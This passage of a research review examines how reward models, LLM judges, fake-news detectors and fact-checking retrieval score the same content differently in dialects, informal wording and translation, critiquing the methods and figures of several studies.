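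*RATE* (2024) shows how a rewrite's side effects can distort this kind of measurement. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a text so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. But GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference. The remedy is to compare the first rewrite with the second, since both carry the same side effects. For dialect, that would mean converting an answer into the dialect, translating it back into Standard English, and comparing those two versions, whereas Mire's team compared converted answers with untouched originals.

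In the human-written pairs, by contrast, the Standard English text is the translation. So in both datasets, more models preferred the original than preferred the altered version. A general preference for unaltered text could explain part of both results.

The other explanation is that scores for tweets mean little. A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and these texts had none, so the team supplied an empty prompt. They acknowledge that nobody knows how this affects the scores. It may matter especially for five of the 17 models, which are chat models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Their score for an answer y to a prompt x is

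log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the probability under the trained model and π_ref the probability under a reference model without that training. The three strongest preferences for African American English all come from this group. Among the other 12 models, five preferred Standard English, five preferred African American English and two had no clear preference, for an average effect of about 0.02.

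Mire's team tried to narrow the disagreement by correlating each model's scores with the classifier's dialect estimate. On the human-written texts, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to texts that looked more like African American English. This is weaker evidence than the paired comparison because it compares texts with different content. The two measures can also conflict. For example, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat preferred the Standard English version within pairs but tended to give higher scores to texts that looked more like African American English.

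The converted pairs show that these models give lower scores to this machine-made text, but it is unclear how much of that is due to dialect. The tweets are too far from the models' ordinary use to rule out a bias against the dialect. A better test would have people who speak the dialect write answers to real prompts, as Mire and colleagues also recommend.

### Answering in the user's dialect

A reward model might reasonably favour an answer that matches the user's dialect, so Mire's team tested this by pairing each prompt with Standard English and African American English versions of the answer. Across the 17 models, the preference for the Standard English version averaged 0.62 when the prompt was in Standard English and 0.57 when it was in African American English, so matching the user's dialect made little difference.

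Language models show a similar pattern when they predict text instead of scoring it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how six models predict the continuation of a text. Standard English was more predictable for all six, even after a passage in African American English. But the results were mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. After a passage in the dialect, Phi-4 chose Standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time.

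Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used Standard English. A reward model's preference for Standard English replies could therefore suit some users, but the same preference is a fault in a truthfulness grader.

### When only the question is in dialect

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning questions that exist in both dialects. The experiment changed only the question. The answer was always the correct one and always had the same wording, so the gap for each question is

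Δr = r(x_SAE, y) − r(x_AAE, y),

where r is the reward, y the answer and x the question in Standard or African American English. A positive gap means that the same correct answer scores lower when the question is in African American English.

Five models had a significant positive gap, three a significant negative one, and two no clear gap. Every model's gap also changed sign depending on the topic. Averaged over the models, the gap was +0.43 for programming questions, +0.04 for maths (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. Reward scales differ greatly between models, so those with the widest scales dominate these averages. Standardized effects by topic were small, at most 0.25, and those for single models reached about 0.4. Mire's team found effects of 0.44 to 1.03 when the answer's dialect changed. The answer's wording therefore seems to matter more than the question's,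 although the two studies used different models and texts.

The bias also depends on the starting model. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and another on the version already trained to follow instructions. The average gap was +0.41 for the first and −0.19 for the second. Because the gaps have opposite signs, a developer who used one model's gap to correct the other's scores would make the bias worse.

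Part of the reason for this instability may lie in how developers train reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that training on pairs of answers uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the training objective unchanged:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

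The training objective does not fix c(x), so c(x) can vary with the topic, the starting model or the dialect of the question. At least four of Yang's ten models were trained on pairs this way.

Such a drift can do harm when a developer pools answers to many questions and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data, but not when the developer picks the best of several answers to one question. In a test on general helpfulness, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of a pool, then shifted the scores prompt by prompt without changing the order of answers to any one prompt. Depending on the reward model, this replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The shifts were not based on dialect, so the figures only show that prompt-level shifts can matter. A consistent dialect gap would lead the developer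 to drop correct answers because of how someone had phrased the question.

Yang also scored word-pieces on their own, as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Pieces found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than pieces found only in the Standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For African American English the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. This suggests that the penalties on whole questions aren't simply the result of dialect words scoring low on their own. But the two sets of words also differ in meaning. "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, so the result is poor evidence that dialect itself raises scores.

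Yang didn't score any wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a gap such as +0.41 is only a shift in scores or whether the reward model also gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Dialect compared with ordinary rewording

A fall of 4 points is less striking when compared with the effect of other small changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models on RewardBench items rewritten in 28 ways. Mire's study also included one of these models, internlm2-20b-reward, which allows a rough comparison.

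| Change to the text | Loss of accuracy, internlm2-20b-reward |
|---|---|
| Conversion to African American English (Mire and colleagues) | 4 points |
| Deleting one word from the prompt and each answer | 3 points |
| Deleting a letter in 30% of words | 6 points |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 8 points |
| Replacing a letter in 30% of words | 10 points |
| Swapping letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets | 35 points |

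For this model, a paraphrase meant to keep the style lowered accuracy twice as much as the dialect conversion did. Other models lost more, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 91% to 75% after paraphrasing. The comparison is loose, because Wu's team left maths out of these tests and Mire's team didn't deliberately exclude it. A paraphrasing model may also tidy up the worse answer, in which case a reward model would be right to score the two answers closer together. Still, Mire's study has no paraphrase or typo control, and these figures suggest that changes of that kind could account for the whole 4-point drop.

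Wu's team reports results by category only for a reward model they trained themselves. Paraphrasing lowered its score by 5.0 points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on chat items with subtle differences, and 11.8 on safety. None of these categories isolates factual correctness. A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), includes three equivalent wordings of each request, but its answers differ in style, not truth.

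Deliberately searching for wordings that mislead a reward model can cause larger errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly replace the words to which a reward model was most sensitive until the model's preference reversed. This measures the worst case, and people rarely produce such wording by accident.

### Rewording when correctness is known

Maths comes closest to a test of truth, because every solution is right or wrong. In RewardBench's maths items, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average across the ten models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95% to 73%, while internlm2-20b-reward did not fall. Some of the models evidently used the format as a clue to which solution was right. The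 same could happen with dialect if most of the good answers in the training data were in Standard English.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score a maths solution step by step. They altered 4,687 solutions without changing the final answer, by adding redundant steps, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, or inserting phrases such as "clearly". They measured inflated scores (score shift) separately from any weakening of the link between score and correctness (loss of discrimination).

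For the model Math-Shepherd, the correlation between score and correctness was only 0.38 to begin with, and reordering lowered it by 0.15. Shihab and colleagues show how this can happen without any consistent bias. If rewording adds random noise to the scores, unrelated to correctness or to the original scores, the correlation ρ becomes

ρ′ = ρ · σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²),

where σ_S is the spread of the original scores and σ_η the spread of the noise. A drop from 0.38 to 0.23 would require noise about 1.3 times as large as the original spread. Some of the drop may be deserved, though, since annotators judged 11% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and the researchers may not have caught them all. The formula applies equally to dialect. A reward model whose reaction to dialect varies unpredictably from one answer to the next can become worse at telling true from false even if its average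 preference is zero.

Changes to a solution's style seem to affect reward models' scores less than changes to its structure. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) edited the style of maths solutions without changing their meaning, and found that scores from two step-by-step reward models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, barely changed.

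## Grading answers and detecting false claims in non-standard English

LLM judges that mark students' answers and classifiers that flag fake news have a narrower job than reward models, so it should be easier to see when wording makes them misjudge truth. However, some of the tests contain no wrong answers, and some use dialect text of doubtful quality.

### Marks for reworded answers

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, Python programming and essay writing. They then reworded every answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer ends "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". Two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the 180 reworded answers from 1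 to 10. The prompt included instructions to grade content only and not to deduct marks for grammar, style or non-standard English.

Both models deducted marks from the essays anyway.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses are statistically significant, but only one of the 12 comparisons in maths and programming is. In that comparison, Qwen took 0.40 points off maths answers with non-native phrasing (p = 0.017). Even if wording had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time.

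The essay penalties were very regular. Llama's penalty for informal essays has a Cohen's d of 4.25. Here d is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, so a value this large mostly means that the losses were nearly all the same. Since marks are whole numbers, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly 2 points to produce these figures. By the same reasoning, Qwen took exactly 1 point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing and nothing off the other two. This looks like a fixed deduction for style (a score shift), which is unfair to a student whose classmates write formally.

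The experiment can't show whether the models also became worse at telling good answers from bad, because it included no bad answers; the researchers' own marks ranged from 7 to 10. In maths, both models gave nearly full marks to most answers however they were worded, and their marks had almost no correlation with the researchers' (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). Consistent marks across different wordings therefore don't show that a grader is useful, since one that gave every answer a 10 would be just as consistent.

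Twenty questions per subject are also too few to establish that wording had no effect on maths scores. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off informal maths answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.0, so the true loss could be close to a full point. Programming is a weak test because most of a Python answer is code, which leaves little to reword.

An essay mark may not measure truth, because the essays are opinion pieces on social topics and have no answer key. The rubric covers correctness and completeness, but a casual rewrite can easily make an argument less precise, and nobody outside the team checked that the rewrites kept the arguments intact. The penalties are good evidence that these two models mark style even when told not to, but poor evidence that wording makes a model judge a true statement false. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as a task becomes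 more subjective, which is plausible, but the ceiling effect in maths could produce the same pattern.

### Badly marked answers in a tidier style

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected real answers that LLM judges had marked badly and tested whether a cleaner style would correct the marks.

Their benchmark has 224 high-school exam answers to 14 maths problems, which experts marked. Four judges received the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the student's answer. The researchers also had LLMs write 224 solutions to the same problems while posing as students. The table shows how often each judge's mark differed from the expert mark by at least 2 points.

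| Judge | Students' answers | LLM-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, every mark was less than 2 points from the first expert's. The marking scheme was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Untidy presentation seems to explain little of why students' answers were harder for the judges. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had mismarked by at least 2 points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. After the rewrite, 64 of the 72 (88.9%) were still at least 2 points off, and only two got exactly the right mark. The rewrite may also have contributed little to the improvement in the other eight. The researchers chose these answers because the judge had marked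 them badly, so some would probably have improved on a second marking without a rewrite.

Style was evidently not the main cause of these errors. But most of the students' original wording was lost before the test began, because the researchers had scanned handwritten answers, corrected the scans with an LLM and translated them into English. Slang or dialect would be unlikely to survive these steps, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of a solution's layout and polish.

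A review of 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro points to other causes. In 26, the model rated the seriousness of a mistake differently from the experts, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about logical gaps. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting, the only group where presentation could plausibly matter much.

Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the students' mistakes were. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, part of a faulty solution and looked at the next step the student actually wrote. Their measure is

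LL = max p(t | C),

where C is the solution so far and t ranges over the word-pieces of that next step. It is the probability that the model gave to the likeliest of those pieces as the next one. The average was 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for LLM-written ones. (A longer step has more pieces and so more chances of a high maximum, but perplexity, which avoids this problem, pointed the same way.) Standardizing the style lowered the students' figure further, to 0.06.

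Both unfamiliar wording and unexpected content may mislead graders. If a student reasons in an unusual way, rewriting the solution in textbook prose leaves the unusual reasoning in place.

None of this conflicts with the essay penalties, since one judge could easily deduct marks for style and also misjudge unusual reasoning.

### Understanding the question

An LLM judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself, which requires understanding the question. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability directly, although its models answered questions and did not grade anything. It used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based converter, to put the questions into six dialects but kept the answer options and any supporting passages in Standard English.

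Pan and colleagues use three datasets, including BoolQ, which contains 9,427 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. They focus on the questions that a model answered correctly in Standard English. Accuracy on those fell by 5.0 to 14.1 points in African American English and by 7.7 to 16.7 points in Singapore English, depending on the model.

Like the VALUE figure for double negatives, these figures include only the answers that got worse, so they overstate the harm. A fairer calculation is possible for Singapore English because the program changed nearly every question. The table shows each kind of change as a share of all BoolQ questions, calculated from Pan and colleagues' reported accuracies.

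| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 10.1% | 4.5% | 5.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8% | 3.7% | 3.1 points |

The net losses were larger than chance would explain. For GPT-4o-mini, McNemar's statistic was about 86, far above the threshold for significance. In African American English, the net losses were smaller, at 3.6 points for Gemma, 2.8 for Mistral and 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini.

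Counting only the right answers a model loses is most misleading when the model is mostly guessing. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, Gemma 2B got 34.1% right in Standard English, when guessing would give 25%. In Singapore English, it lost 21.6% of its previously right answers, but its overall accuracy was still 34.1% because it gained as many right answers as it lost.

Some of the net losses need correcting too. The largest is 6.1 points, for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU in Chicano English. The program changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 questions, and Pan and colleagues compare the model's accuracy on the changed questions with its Standard English accuracy on the full set. Only 4.8% of the model's right answers became wrong, so the true loss can't exceed about 3.3 points. The rest of the gap must be because the changed questions were already harder in Standard English.

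MMLU probably better indicates how a judge without a reference would perform, because BoolQ supplies a passage that contains the answer. GPT-4o-mini's net loss on MMLU was 2.3 points in African American English and 2.8 in Singapore English. A judge might do better because the answer it is grading can help it infer what the question meant, or worse if that answer is also in dialect. This experiment didn't test either possibility, and all three models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

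A few grammar rules did much of the damage. Pan and colleagues applied the rules one at a time and singled out three:

- "it" where Standard English has "there", as in "It's a man at the door"
- no "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, as in "She a doctor"
- "y'all" for "you"

On the questions where each rule applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost with the full dialect, and for 64% to 85% in the three American dialects examined. Dropping "the", by contrast, rarely lowered accuracy. Perplexity explains part of the pattern, since Singapore English had the least expected wording and lowered accuracy the most. But a missing "the" is also unexpected, so how an edit changes the reading of a sentence seems to matter too. For example, a model that reads the "it" in "It's a man at the door" as an ordinary pronoun will try to match it to a referent.

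### Fake-news detectors in 50 dialects

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of dialect and false claims. It uses Multi-VALUE to convert true and false texts from nine existing collections, including tweets, political statements and health claims about COVID-19, into 50 dialects. The resulting 194,960 samples are versions of at most 4,247 originals, so the test is effectively much smaller.

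Lucas and colleagues tested 16 detectors. Ten were trained classifiers: seven transformers from the same family as BERT (a 2018 language model) and three older kinds of neural network. The other six were small LLMs, which were given a text and told to answer "real" or "fake". None of the 16 looked up evidence, so they couldn't check whether a flu shot raises the risk of coronavirus by 36%, one of the false claims in the data. They had to rely on what they learned in training and on how false texts usually sound, so a change in wording is likely to mislead them.

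The scores are F1 scores. For false texts,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged texts that really are false and R the share of false texts that the detector flags. Lucas and colleagues compute the same figure for true texts and average the two. Like the averages of strict and lenient error, F1 doesn't reveal which kind of mistake became more common.

On human-written text, nine of the ten trained classifiers lost between 1.4 and 3.6 points on average across the dialects. The tenth, CT-BERT, gained 11.4 points, mainly because it started from an oddly low 85.9% in Standard English. Results varied widely between dialects. The table shows five detectors trained only on Standard English. Chicano English is the dialect the program changed least, and basilectal Fiji English, the variety in Fiji furthest from the standard, is among those it changed most.

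| Detector | Standard English | Average of 50 dialects | Chicano English | Basilectal Fiji English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (transformer) | 98.2% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-Large (transformer) | 98.1% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| TextCNN (older network) | 96.9% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.6% |
| BiGRU (older network) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 83.4% |
| dEFEND (older network) | 97.5% | 93.9% | 98.8% | 81.2% |

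The three older networks make more errors as the dialect gets heavier, which is the pattern a real dialect effect should produce. They do slightly better on Chicano English than on the originals, but lose between 7 and 16 points on basilectal Fiji English.

mDeBERTa scores almost the same on the lightest and heaviest conversions. Its loss of 1.5 points therefore probably comes mostly from something all the converted texts share, such as side effects of the conversion or the choice of texts that passed the quality filters, rather than from dialect. When trained on a single dialect and tested on the 49 others, mDeBERTa still averaged about 97%, which also suggests that dialect grammar has little effect on it. BERT-Large is somewhere in between, with most of its loss already present in Chicano English.

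The largest drops came from detectors trained and tested on a mixture of human-written and AI-written text. RoBERTa fell from 87.3% in Standard English to 67.3% in dialect, and XLM-R fell from 63.3% to 30.2%. But XLM-R was already performing poorly in Standard English, and a detector that gives every text the same label would score about 33% on a balanced test. These drops look more like the result of faulty training than a typical effect of dialect. The other eight detectors changed by at most 2.9 points, and RoBERTa reached 97.1% after training on dialect text.

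On purely AI-written text, all ten classifiers scored 0.5 to 1.9 points higher in dialect than in Standard English. Lucas and colleagues suggest that converting text to dialect preserves the statistical traces of AI writing but removes the stylistic clues in human writing.

These results may be unreliable. On each of the ten classifiers, sixteen dialects, including Chicano, Nigerian, Pakistani and Falkland Islands English, have exactly the same score as one another, both for AI-written text and for the mixture. That would be very unlikely if each dialect had been measured separately. The scores for human-written text vary between dialects, as expected.

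The small LLMs' scores fell more than the trained classifiers' did. Mistral 7B fell from 89.3% to 78.3%, Llama 3.1 8B from 87.3% to 67.2%, and Gemma 3 1B from 75.7% to 48.4%. The other three performed very poorly in Standard English too, partly because they often failed to give a usable label. Llama 3.2 1B gave no usable label 98% of the time.

The better LLM results conflict with a separate table, in which Mistral misses 98.8% of false texts in Standard English. A detector that misses that many can't have an F1 above about 51%, so this table and the score of 89.3% can't both be right. A follow-up with different prompts seems to be tiny, since each dialect score it reports could come from ten texts, five of them false. These experiments provide weak evidence about small LLMs and very little about frontier models, which Lucas and colleagues did not test.

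### False alarms or missed falsehoods

A detector that flags true statements in dialect as false silences the speakers, and one that misses false statements leaves their readers unprotected. Lucas and colleagues analysed the direction of the errors on human-written text in two ways and got opposite answers.

The first analysis uses error rates. Across the 50 dialects, the ten classifiers missed on average 1.4 percentage points more of the false texts and wrongly flagged 0.6 points more of the true ones. By this measure, missed falsehoods were the larger problem in 33 dialects.

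The second counts texts that a detector judged correctly in Standard English but wrongly in dialect. Across eight classifiers, these were 27,020 true texts flagged as false and 4,169 false texts judged true, a ratio of 6.5 to 1.

The false-alarm count and the rate tables can't both be right. In the count, basilectal Fiji English has the most false alarms, with 1,294 across the eight classifiers. In the rate tables, the same classifiers flag between 0.4% and 7.0% of true texts in that dialect. Those rates add up to 20.8%, so 1,294 false alarms would require more than 6,200 true texts, but the corpus has at most 4,247 texts in any dialect.

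The most likely explanation is that one analysis reversed its labels. In the count, dEFEND has by far the most false alarms (6,094) and the fewest misses (219) of the eight detectors. In the rate tables, it flags only 0.4% of true texts in basilectal Fiji English but misses 31.4% of false ones. TextCNN shows the reverse pattern, with the most misses in the count and the highest false-alarm rates in the tables. If the labels in one analysis are switched, the two analyses agree well, and about 1,200 texts would be enough to produce the 1,294 errors.

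The printed examples support the count. The texts listed as missed falsehoods are recognizably false, such as the claim about flu shots or one that alcoholic drinks may reduce the risk of coronavirus infection. A text listed as a false alarm is a sober statement that experts want to resolve questions of vaccine safety before vaccination begins. So dialect probably caused detectors mainly to flag true statements as false, but only a corrected version of the analysis could settle this.

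If the count is right, false alarms were most common in short texts. Tweets made up about a third of the test data but 71.7% of the false alarms, probably because a few dialect features account for more of a short text. Lucas and colleagues trace many of the errors to word forms that are rare in Standard English text, such as "them" after a noun to mark a plural ("expert them") or "a-" before a verb ("a-raising").

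They also found that 81.4% of the false alarms came with a confidence above 0.95, and conclude that adjusting a detector's threshold would not help. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the researchers give no figures for confidence on correct answers. Classifiers like these often assign very high confidence to both right and wrong answers. If the correct answers had still higher confidence, a stricter threshold could remove some of the errors.

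### The quality of the converted texts

*DIA-HARM*'s findings also depend on whether the converted texts still make the same claims. Lucas and colleagues filtered them with six automatic measures of similarity and kept 93.7%. They set lenient limits because measures developed on Standard English may penalize real dialect. For instance, a text's BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning, only had to exceed 0.50, and the average was 0.83.

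The filters were better at removing texts that had hardly changed than texts whose meaning had changed. They removed 29% of the Chicano English texts, more than for any other dialect, because so many were nearly identical to the originals. They removed 0.5% of the Hong Kong English texts, which had been edited much more heavily.

The researchers also had an LLM list the changes in each text and compare them with the linguistic atlas behind Multi-VALUE, though they didn't use this check as a filter. On average, only about 20% of the changes in human-written text and 10% of those in AI-written text matched a feature recorded for the target dialect. The LLM may have misjudged many of the changes, but these figures are low enough to be worrying.

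Some of the printed examples are plainly wrong. "I voted with Trump on trade" became "She voted Trump trade", which changes who voted, so the original label may no longer apply. Elsewhere, "covid-19" became "covid-", and a comparison between two kinds of travel restriction lost the word "than". A detector that changes its verdict on such a text may be reacting to these errors rather than to dialect.

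Lucas and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real dialect also differs from Standard English in vocabulary and in how people organize what they say. But the damaged texts and the density of the edits inflate the measured effect, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The best check would use false claims that speakers wrote in their own dialect, but Lucas and colleagues say no such dataset exists.

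### Failures before the verdict

A fact-checking system that looks up evidence typically finds relevant documents, picks out the sentences that bear on the claim, and decides whether they support or refute it. The claim's wording can lead the system to retrieve the wrong documents, even if wording has no effect on how it judges the evidence.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, took claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, and rewrote them in a conversational style. One retrieval system found the right documents for 90.0% of the original claims but only 72.2% of the colloquial ones. Even fillers such as "yeah" and "you know" caused failures.

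The effect on the final verdict depends on how well the system does without the right document. If r is the share of claims for which it finds the document, a its accuracy when it has the document and g its accuracy when it doesn't, overall accuracy is

r·a + (1 − r)·g.

If a is 90% and g is 40%, accuracy falls from 85% to 76% when r drops from 90.0% to 72.2%, even though the part of the system that weighs the evidence has not changed. The extra errors also tend to be of one kind, because a cautious system that finds nothing will usually report that it lacks evidence. It then fails to confirm true claims or refute false ones.

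These retrieval figures are now mainly of historical interest because a current LLM with web search usually writes its own queries and can easily leave out filler such as "you know". It still needs the names and numbers in the claim, so a spelling that disguises a name could do more harm than filler.

Many fact-checkers skip the search for evidence when someone has already checked the same claim. Their software turns the new claim and each published fact-check into an embedding and looks for the closest match. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited claims in six ways that people change them online, including putting them into dialect, adding typos and having an LLM rewrite them. Ordinary embedding models often failed to find the right fact-check for an edited claim. Embedding models built from LLMs handled the edits better but needed more computation.

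A second model that reordered the closest matches recovered only part of the loss. It can move the right fact-check up the shortlist, but it can't add one that the first search missed. If a user rewords a false claim that was refuted months ago, the system can therefore treat it as new, even when it would have matched the claim to its fact-check if the first search had found it.

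## Scores for the same content in different languages

Translating an answer often changes its score, and whether the score rises or falls depends partly on how the grader works. In the largest test, graders that score one answer at a time gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Graders that compare two answers are usually most accurate in English, and many tend to choose an English answer over one in another language.

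### One answer at a time

Zhou and colleagues tested eight graders on RewardBench and its professional translations into 22 languages. Four were LLM judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) that gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Every grader scored the same set of about 400 answers in each language.

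All eight graders scored some languages significantly higher than others. The LLM judges gave Hindi answers an average of 3.71 and Italian ones 3.20, with English near the bottom at 3.25. The reward models scored Greek highest and English lowest, about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Zhou's team compared each language's average reward with its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less text generally scored higher. The correlation was weaker for the LLM judges, and some languages didn't fit the pattern. Indonesian has far less text than Chinese, for example, but the reward models scored the two equally low.

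The researchers class all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, so even the languages with less text have a moderate amount. None is African, and the results may not extend to languages that a grader can barely read.

The table shows the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring language in each category. For the last column, the researchers set a single threshold for all languages at the median score and compared acceptance rates.

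| Category | LLM judges (1–5 scale) | Reward models (standard deviations) | Acceptance rate, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.97 | 34 points |
| Harder chat | 0.77 | 1.62 | 43 points |
| Safety | 0.50 | 1.46 | 37 points |
| Maths and code | 0.39 | 0.46 | 20 points |

Scores differ least between languages in maths and code, where an answer is either right or wrong. That is mildly reassuring about truthfulness graders, but the differences could equally be small because those answers contain many symbols that stay the same in translation.

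A gap of 43 points can arise even if language has only a small influence on scores. Within a category, language explains about 4.4% of the variation in a reward model's scores, on average, so the standard deviation between languages is about √0.044 = 0.21 of the overall standard deviation. If the language averages follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 23 will typically differ by 3.9 times that amount, or about 0.8 overall standard deviations. With a threshold midway between them, one language would have 66% of its answers accepted and the other 34%. That gap is close to the average of 33 points that Zhou's team measured. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language, but this only works if the system identifies the language correctly, which is difficult when a text mixes two.

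Acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages even where pairwise accuracy exceeded 95%. Zhou and colleagues stress that these gaps coexist with pairwise accuracy above 90%, but not every grader was that accurate. Averaged over chat and safety, pairwise accuracy ranged from 80% for Aya Expanse to 91% for the reward model BTRM-Qwen2-7B. Some graders also became much worse at ranking answers in other languages. On chat, the reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked 97% of English pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew pairs, when guessing would get about 50%.

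Zhou's team took all the higher scores from the worse answer in each pair, so the scores have two possible explanations. A bad answer could score higher in Hindi because the grader gives higher scores in Hindi generally (a score shift) or because it fails to detect faults that it would detect in English (a loss of discrimination). The researchers suspect that graders give higher scores when they are uncertain about a language. However, once they removed each language's average, rewards varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as would happen if graders distinguished less sharply between answers in those three languages. Scoring the better answers as well would help to settle the question, because only a score shift would raise their scores too.

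### Two later judges

Zhou's team repeated the test on two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using the safety and harder chat items. The team calls both judges frontier models, but they are far behind the best models of late 2026.

| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest language (1–5 scale) | Rank correlation with web text | Gap in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
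| GPT-4.1-mini | Harder chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Harder chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

Hindi and Hebrew were among the three most generously scored languages in all four tests. Qwen3-32B had the widest gaps even though it reasoned before answering, so reasoning alone evidently doesn't remove the effect.

### The language of the instructions

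For the LLM judges, Zhou's team translated the grading instructions along with the answers, so a judge scoring a Hindi answer also received Hindi instructions. Either could have raised the score, especially since the instructions called for an "absolute quality score" without explaining what a 2 or a 4 meant.

Translating only the grading instructions can change scores considerably. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four judges score texts in 27 languages, most of them human-written reference answers, and then translated the instructions and rubric but not the texts. Average scores rose by 0.83 for Gemma 3 27B and fell by 0.32 for Aya Expanse 32B, 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.10 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Gemma's rise is partly a recovery from the strangely low scores it gave good answers with the plain English prompt, such as an average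 of 2.29 on question answering. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so poor translations may account for some of the changes.

The instructions probably did not cause the pattern that Zhou's team found. Both studies tested Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 72B in Persian. In Mehrabi and colleagues' test, Persian instructions lowered Aya's scores by 1.19 points and Qwen's by 0.78. In Zhou's test, both models received Persian instructions and still scored Persian answers above English ones, by 0.25 and 0.37 points. If the instructions had the same effect there, the difference would have been larger without them. The reward models are stronger evidence, because they received only a question and an answer, without instructions, and their scores were more closely linked with web text.

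Changing the prompt can even reverse which language judges favour. On average, Mehrabi's four judges favoured the low-resource languages by 0.13 points with one English prompt, but favoured English by 0.21 with another that asked them to reason step by step. These figures are only a rough guide because the two prompts covered different sets of tasks, and the English and low-resource texts were often not translations of each other. Still, a finding that judges are generous or harsh in a language may apply only to the prompt used.

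### Two answers in the same language

Comparing two answers in the same language side by side cancels any bonus the grader gives that language, just as pairwise training cancels a constant added to every score for a prompt. The comparison therefore measures only whether the grader can tell the better answer from the worse one.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with MMLU exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. (This is a different team from the one that tested the 23 languages.) Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, without an answer key. These are general-purpose judges, but the task is close to judging truth.

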